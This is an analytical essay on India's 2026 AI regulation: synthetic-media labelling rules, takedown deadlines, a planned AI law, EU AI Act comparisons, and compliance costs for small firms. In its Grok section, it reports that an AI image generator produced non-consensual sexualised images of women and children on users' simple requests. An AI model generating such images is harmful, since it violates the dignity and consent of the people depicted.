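### Labels and a three-hour deadline

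On 10 February 2026 MeitY amended the IT Rules to add binding ex ante requirements for synthetic media, which took effect ten days later. Platforms must label AI-generated images, audio and video prominently and embed markers that show where the material came from. The largest social media platforms must also check what users declare about their uploads. Mondaq's *The regulation of synthetic media in India*, a legal commentary, describes this as a move from regulating what people post to regulating how they create it.

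The new rules partly account for context. They cover only material that looks authentic, and they exclude routine editing, accessibility improvements and good-faith educational or design work. The definition does not cover text, so Grok's written replies of 2025 would not have needed a label. However, in Padmanabhan's *New deepfake rules tighten platform liability, leave grey areas* (2026), legal experts point out that the amendments do not create a separate deepfake offence and leave questions about intent open. A satirist and a fraudster who make equally realistic videos of a minister face the same labelling duty, although Bal would want the law to treat them differently. The duty is still arguably proportionate, because a label restricts the satirist much less than a ban would.

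The Week's *From draft to notification* (2026), an opinion article, objects that the rules push platforms towards monitoring content proactively. A platform that must verify users' declarations has to examine uploads before anyone complains, which is quite different from ex post review. This duty falls on the largest platforms, which largely addresses Bal's concern about small firms.

The three-hour removal deadline is harder to reconcile with her position. According to LexisNexis' *What has government laid down on AI labelling?* (2026), the limit is only two hours in some cases, and the shorter limits apply to all content, whether or not AI made it. Three hours may be too long to leave up a false video that is inciting a riot. But when an official objects to a joke about a politician, the platform has no realistic chance to ask a court whether the order is lawful, so it will probably delete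 the post first. Bal wanted a court to make that decision, but the court may get to it only after the post is gone.

The deadline is also harder for small platforms to meet, because they need someone on call day and night to receive and assess orders, and large companies already employ such people. Although MeitY had consulted on a draft, businesses had ten days to adapt to the final text.

In April MeitY proposed a further change that would require labels to stay visible throughout a video. It extended the deadline for public comment from 29 April to 7 May, according to Chambers' *India tightens oversight on AI generated content under IT rules* (2026). A continuous label would help viewers who see only a short clip from a longer fake. But unless MeitY added an exception, the label would also have to stay on screen throughout an artistic film with realistic AI scenes, the kind of uniform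 treatment Bal criticises.

### The planned AI law

On 11 June 2026 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told the Press Trust of India that India needed a new law specifically for AI, because the IT Act dated from a very different world. IAPP's *Notes from the Asia Pacific region* (2026) observed that this seemed to contradict the government's earlier position. The contradiction is partly one of timing, since Ravindran's committee had rejected a separate law only for the time being and had listed new laws among its long-term tasks, but the minister asked for one seven months later.

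Krishnan similarly said in July that existing law had been adequate for the first problems, such as deepfakes, according to The Pioneer. Krishnan said officials could draft a separate law, but declined to predict when it might appear. Divisions within the government may explain some of the changes of direction. In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment found that MeitY favoured light regulation while other parts of the government wanted more. One official suggested that another agency's influence had led to the March 2024 advisory.

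On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month, focused on safety and deepfakes. The minister said that legislation alone could not govern AI, that India needed a "techno-legal solution", and that industry would have to take primary responsibility for the risks, according to an IANS news agency report carried by Prokerala, *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026) described the paper as the foundation of India's regulatory framework for AI.

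A "techno-legal" measure is a legal requirement that engineers build into a system. For example, a data-sharing service might release a person's records only with a digital token proving consent, or an image generator might watermark everything it makes. Ravindran's committee favoured such measures partly because automation can make compliance cheaper, which would help small firms. But software applies a built-in rule to everybody in the same way. A historian's image would get the same watermark as one made to start a riot, so techno-legal measures are better suited to consent and record-keeping than to the speech disputes Bal wrote about. The committee also warned that malicious users can get around content-tracing tools and that these tools can threaten privacy.

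A future law's rules on safe harbour and its method of sorting systems by risk would matter most to Bal's position. The committee had asked for work on an amendment to the IT Act to clarify who is liable for an AI system's output, and on a risk framework based on evidence of harm in India, with special attention to groups such as women and children. A statute along these lines could meet her criteria, even as a horizontal law, if it kept duties light for low-risk uses and small firms and imposed no general licensing requirement.

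On 23 October Vaishnaw went further and said that AI's risks now warranted a law and that public consultation would follow in the coming weeks, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). The consultation paper had still not appeared on 6 December, when Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the ministry blamed the delay on recent advances in AI. There was worldwide concern about AI and encryption at the time.

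The ministry's explanation gives some support to Bal's case for adaptive rules, since the technology changed while officials were still preparing a paper about it. But waiting also leaves companies without clear rules. Bal asked in April 2025 whether Grok counts as part of X's intermediary service, and there is still no statute that settles the question for Indian companies that put chatbots on their own platforms.

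## The case for a general AI law and where it conflicts with Bal's

Indian supporters of a general AI law mostly start with people affected by decisions that software helped to make, who get little attention in Bal's essays. In May 2024 Giridhar and Singh pointed out that organisations in India were already using AI in insurance, facial recognition and employment. Companies had no legal duty to disclose this or to aim for accurate and non-discriminatory results. The two researchers value the EU AI Act for its baseline duties for high-risk systems in every sector. India's sectoral regulators can't easily set such duties for recruitment software, because none of them is clearly responsible for it.

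*From Guidelines to Law* (Pattanaik, 2026) describes a widow in Hyderabad who lost her family's subsidised rice because Samagra Vedika, a computer system of the Telangana state government, confused her late husband, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner of a similar name. Thousands of families lost their rations because of the system, and officials left it to them to prove that they were poor enough. The widow did not need a disclosure to know that something had gone wrong, but no law required anyone to explain the decision or review it.

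This is a difficult case for ex post review. The widow had noticed the harm and knew whom to blame, which is when complaints are supposed to work, but she had to argue her case while short of food and against officials who trusted the computer's output. Under the EU AI Act, software that public authorities use to grant, reduce or revoke welfare benefits is high-risk, so the authority would need a competent person overseeing it from the start. To cover this case, an Indian law would have to define AI broadly enough to include what may have been fairly simple record-matching.

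Pattanaik wants India to borrow the EU's risk tiers, learn from Europe's mistakes and hold the state to the same standard as business. India's binding rules on AI so far apply almost entirely to platforms and companies. They also come from a single ministry, with no vote in Parliament, so officials can issue and reverse them easily. Pattanaik's example is the March 2024 advisory. Bal also uses it, but her objection was that MeitY had gone beyond its powers, and a statute is the usual way to grant and limit a ministry's powers. Nothing in her essays conflicts with binding the state, and her distrust of official discretion arguably supports it.

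Jain and Tiwari (2026), in *India's AI Reckoning*, are more concerned about people who lose their jobs. India has a very large, young population and weak safety nets, and technology companies are restructuring their workforces in the name of efficiency. Jain and Tiwari think foreign AI laws mostly don't address this problem. They want Indian legislation to cover skills and income support, perhaps even a universal basic income. The government has taken up part of this by including skilling among the themes of its planned consultation paper, according to Aryan (2026) in *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw*. But Jain and Tiwari don't estimate job losses, and income support depends more on budgets than on duties for AI providers. A labour or welfare law could provide it without an AI law.

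They disagree with Bal on licensing. They would designate healthcare and finance as high-risk and require "rigorous regulatory approval" before anyone deploys AI-led automation there. This is narrower than the blanket permission requirement Bal opposed, but it goes further than the EU AI Act, under which the provider of a credit-scoring tool assesses its own product.

### Can a rule written in advance respect context?

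In *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, the law professors Kaminski and Selbst (2026) trace the Act's structure to European product safety law. Product safety rules generally depend on what a product is for, which is how the Act takes context into account. The Act is not a general licensing scheme, so Bal's objection to blanket permission doesn't directly apply to it. Its risk tiers can't distinguish the historian in Bal's example from the inciter, but the Act mostly leaves questions of intent to other law.

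Bal has not made this argument, but her best reply would be that a list of risky uses is only the legislators' guess about context. Giridhar and Singh, who support regulation, supply an example. The Act bans emotion recognition in schools and workplaces but allows it for migration control and law enforcement, although critics call the technology inaccurate. They conclude that the Act's risk assessments were influenced by social and political contexts as well as by the potential for harm. A migrant whom border officials misjudge arguably needs the protection more than an office worker does. The list also takes a long time to become usable. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* notes that the Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were still a draft in July 2026, two years after the Act became law.

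More of Bal's objection holds against the duties on general-purpose models. A developer owes the same documentation and training-data summary whether its customers build refund bots or software that ranks job applicants. Giridhar and Singh also note that these models fall outside the risk tiers because people can use them for so many tasks. The stricter duties depend on the number of operations used to train a model, not on how people use it, even though a smaller model with poor safeguards could do more damage than a larger one with good safeguards.

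But a uniform duty can help in a particular context. A start-up that builds a recruitment tool on another company's model needs to know the model's limits to test the tool properly, and the model's developer has that information. Bal could answer that the start-up should ask for it in the contract, but a small Indian firm usually has little bargaining power when buying from one of the world's largest technology companies. Her criticism applies more strongly to the training-data summary, because the companies in her 2026 survey found it hard to trace where public data came from. Still, a summary requires much less work than checking every item.

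Ex post review needs records. An opinion article in The Sunday Guardian proposed that providers of high-risk systems and large general-purpose models document risk assessments before deployment, at significant updates and after serious incidents. Without these records, its author warned, any later attempt to govern AI would be "largely performative", because nobody could work out where a harm arose. A court asked to divide blame between a user and a developer would have the same difficulty. Bal already accepts due diligence, so she could accept such a duty. The dispute would then be about which firms must keep records and how many.

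European data could settle much of this after December 2027, when the duties for high-risk uses begin. If many high-risk systems turn out to be harmless, or many serious incidents come from systems in the lower tiers, Bal will have good grounds to say that lawmakers cannot sort uses by risk in advance. The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, so researchers could already ask companies that build on those models whether the documentation they receive has changed what they test.

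### Is existing law enough?

The Grok episode of January 2026 is a useful test because Indian officials had only existing law to work with. Grok gained image generation and editing in December 2024 and a "spicy mode" in 2025. According to *Analyzing Regulatory Gaps Revealed by India's Response to the Grok Debacle* (Deshpande and Anam, 2026), these features led to sexually explicit images of women and children, made without consent, spreading on X. The MP Priyanka Chaturvedi wrote to the IT minister that men were using fake accounts to post women's photographs and prompting Grok to "minimise their clothing". They were also doing this to pictures women had posted themselves.

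MeitY wrote to X on 2 January. The Tribune's *MeitY writes to X over "misuse of Grok AI" for obscene content* quotes the letter at length. The ministry ordered X to:

- review how Grok processed prompts, generated output and handled images, and make sure its safeguards stopped unlawful content;
- remove the unlawful images without destroying evidence;
- suspend or terminate the accounts of users who broke the rules;
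- report within 72 hours on what it had done.

If X failed in its due diligence, the ministry warned, it would lose safe harbour.

X asked for two more days and got them, Sinha (2026) reported in *India Cautiously Locks Horns with X Over Grok 'Undressing' Controversy*. Its reply of 7 January was long, but government sources quoted in ThePrint's *Reply not adequate* (2026) said it left out details of removals and of steps to prevent a repeat. Outlook Business' *Grok Content Concerns* reported that the ministry sent a second notice and that officials complained X had not clearly explained which technical safeguards would stop people creating such images. By 11 January X had "accepted its mistake", government sources said in Deccan Herald's *Grok AI obscene content*. About 3,500 items and more than 600 accounts were gone. Ten days later, Deshpande and Anam pointed out that nobody had independently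 verified the scale of the harm, the number of victims or the adequacy of the fixes.

Policy Circle's *Grok episode* attributes all this to weak enforcement. It argues that Indian law already prohibited the images and required platforms to have safeguards, which X did not apply seriously. It proposes audits, financial penalties, complaint channels that work within hours, and loss of safe harbour for repeat offenders. The article says that officials already have these powers but seldom use them, yet it does not name the provision that would let an official order a third-party audit of a high-risk AI system. Requiring such an audit before release would also be an ex ante rule. In July 2025, Policy Circle's *EU's AI Act shows the way; India must move to playbooks* had called for conformity checks and audit trails before algorithms decide loans, jobs or benefits.

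Deshpande and Anam, lawyers at the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, think India lacked the law it needed. MeitY dealt with X as an intermediary and opened no investigation of Grok as an AI system. A stand-alone image generator might not count as an intermediary, which would leave India no clear way to require testing before release, built-in consent checks or independent oversight. They also object to treating the images as a problem of obscenity, because they think the wrong lies in the lack of consent, whether or not a court would find a particular picture obscene.

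The enforcement reading explains the removals fairly well, because MeitY demanded deletions and X made them within days. It is less convincing about prevention. The ministry could ask for safer design, but its main threat was to X's safe harbour, and government sources told the Press Trust of India that this immunity was for intermediaries like X, not for Grok. The threat had force because Grok was part of a platform that could lose its safe harbour. A company that offers only an image generator might have no safe harbour for MeitY to remove. It could still face a lawsuit or prosecution, but only if someone brought one.

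India has since filled some of this gap without a new statute. The February 2026 amendments to the IT Rules require reasonable technical measures against unlawful synthetic content. Prokerala's *Govt to ensure internet remains free from obscene content, deepfakes* (2026) reports that in August a junior minister, L. Murugan, told Parliament that the IT Act and Rules together were a "comprehensive framework" for unlawful content. The EU took longer. It already had a general AI law when the scandal broke, but that law did not specifically ban such systems, and the new ban began to apply only on 2 December 2026. India had a head start, since MeitY was already drafting rules when the images spread. Still, the comparison helps Bal's case, because having a general law did not make Europe quicker.

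The ban did let the EU act directly against the developer. Michael McNamara, one of the European Parliament's negotiators, said in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* that the ban gave the EU "the tools to act" if providers do not deal with such systems themselves. The provider is liable whether or not it also runs a social media platform.

Bal's 2025 essays on Grok predate the image scandal, so her reply here is a reconstruction. Her proposed safe harbour for developers need not rule out liability in this case, since in Chaturvedi's account users got the images by simply asking Grok for them, without any sophisticated attack. She could say that Parliament needs only a short amendment to settle when a developer is liable for unlawful output from its generator. This is a good reply to the claim that the scandal proves the need for a law that also covers credit scoring and medical devices.

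Stronger enforcement under the IT Rules would create two difficulties for Bal. The first is that it mostly means more removal orders, which often come from officials rather than the courts she prefers. *Govt sought removal of 2.44 lakh URLs in five months* (Mishra, 2026) reported 244,000 government requests to social media platforms between March and July, 82% of them from the states. According to *Blocked, never told why* (Surya and Usmani), Meta restricted 5.44 million items in India from January to June, 194 times as many as a year earlier. These figures cover all kinds of content, and many of the removals may have been justified. The second difficulty is that people cannot easily challenge a removal if nobody tells them why it happened.

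Bal's other difficulty is that courts are slow, both in India and elsewhere. Outlook India's *'Weak Safeguards Were A Feature'* (2026) reports that Virginia and Oregon did not sue over inadequate safeguards in Grok until November 2026. Hindustan Times' *SpaceX's AI subsidiary rejects liability in UK lawmaker's lawsuit* (2026) reports that the SpaceX subsidiary behind Grok denies liability in a British lawmaker's case, arguing that the images were clearly fictional. If that defence succeeds, a woman who never consented to a picture could lose her case because viewers knew it was fake.

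Indian judges do act on AI. *Regulation By Injunction* (Verma and Luthra, 2026) describes courts shaping policy through cases on cloned voices, fabricated videos and false endorsements. An injunction can come quickly, but the victim has to find the fake and pay a lawyer, which is easier for a film star than for most of the women in the Grok images. In October 2026, in *Just Rights For Children Alliance vs S. Harish* (2026), the Supreme Court of India also set out a framework for detecting and removing child sexual abuse material, including a national database of web addresses and hashes (digital fingerprints of files). Hashes help platforms find copies of images already identified, but they can't flag an image that a generator has just made, so safeguards in the generator still matter.

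An Indian judgment against a stand-alone generator would show whether existing law applies to the developer and how long a victim has to wait. Independent counts of non-consensual images before and after the February amendments would help show whether the new rules prevent harm or mainly speed up deletion.

### What does compliance cost a small firm?

The high-risk duties in the EU AI Act depend on what a product does, not on the size of the company that makes it. TechRound's *Experts Comment* gives the example of a three-person start-up whose CV-screening tool must meet the same requirements as an identical tool from a company of 10,000 people, at a six-figure cost in legal, technical and monitoring work. There is a reason to treat them alike, since a rejected candidate suffers equally from either tool, but the expense could put the start-up out of business.

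The German AI Association, an industry body, put the annual cost at €300,000 in 2025: more than €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for staff. *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an opinion article from the industry side in The Parliament Magazine, cites this figure. *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, says the association and the General Catalyst Institute interviewed 23 leading European AI providers, including the defence company Helsing and the model developer Mistral. Neither is a typical small business, and all 23 had an interest in lighter rules. The technical standards were also still in draft. The certification cost may not apply to a recruitment tool, since its provider can assess the product itself. The magazine's €31 billion total calls for even more caution, because the article's references include a Commission study from 2021, three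 years before the Act became law.

TechRound also reports a February 2026 survey by ACT, a trade group for app developers. About 58% of developers in the EU and UK said regulation had delayed their launches, and firms estimated that legal uncertainty cost them an average of between €94,000 and €322,000 a year. These figures cannot reflect the cost of complying with the AI Act's high-risk duties, which were not yet in force, but they may include preparation, caution and the effects of other laws. The survey is better evidence that unclear law is expensive than that those duties are, and the expense of unclear law also counts against the case-by-case rulings Bal prefers.

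Earlier cost estimates are now mainly of historical interest. Intellera (2022) built on the Commission's 2021 study. Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *AI Act help or hindrance SMEs* describes the four scenarios Intellera used, one of which added compliance and assessment costs for a modelled small firm under the draft Act. Intellera warned that high costs could cripple small firms, but it also believed that trustworthy AI needed better regulation, so the warning was not simply lobbying. The website State of AI still lists a cost of up to €400,000 per high-risk system for a small firm, but that figure dates from July 2021.

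Total costs also depend on how many firms have high-risk products. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* classified 628 German AI start-ups and more than 2,400 uses of AI, and concluded that high-risk start-ups were more numerous than commonly assumed. This is better evidence than a handful of interviews, though it doesn't measure how much the firms that face the duties will spend.

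The EU gives small firms some relief through a lower cap on fines and priority access to regulatory sandboxes. The Omnibus extended such support to somewhat larger companies, so a growing firm no longer loses it as soon as it stops counting as small, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). The Omnibus also widened the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes, which could make it easier to test a recruitment tool. None of this removes the main fixed costs. The lower cap helps firms that break the rules, but the three-person start-up still has to write the documentation and run the tests before its first sale.

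Bal has already answered much of this argument by warning about rules written with famous companies in mind. The European figures are uncertain, but they don't refute her. However, she has offered no comparable figure for her own approach. Policy Circle, which shares her worry about start-ups, doubts that India has the litigation capacity to punish harms after they occur, as the United States tries to do. Defending one long case might cost a small Indian firm more than a year of paperwork would.

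An Indian law could also treat each duty according to its cost. Telling applicants that software ranks them costs very little, so even the smallest firm could do it. A full conformity assessment is the expensive duty, and Parliament could subsidise it or require it only for the riskiest uses. To decide well, Parliament would need the accounts of small European providers from after December 2027, with one-off and yearly costs listed separately, and the legal bills of Indian start-ups that have defended an AI product in court.
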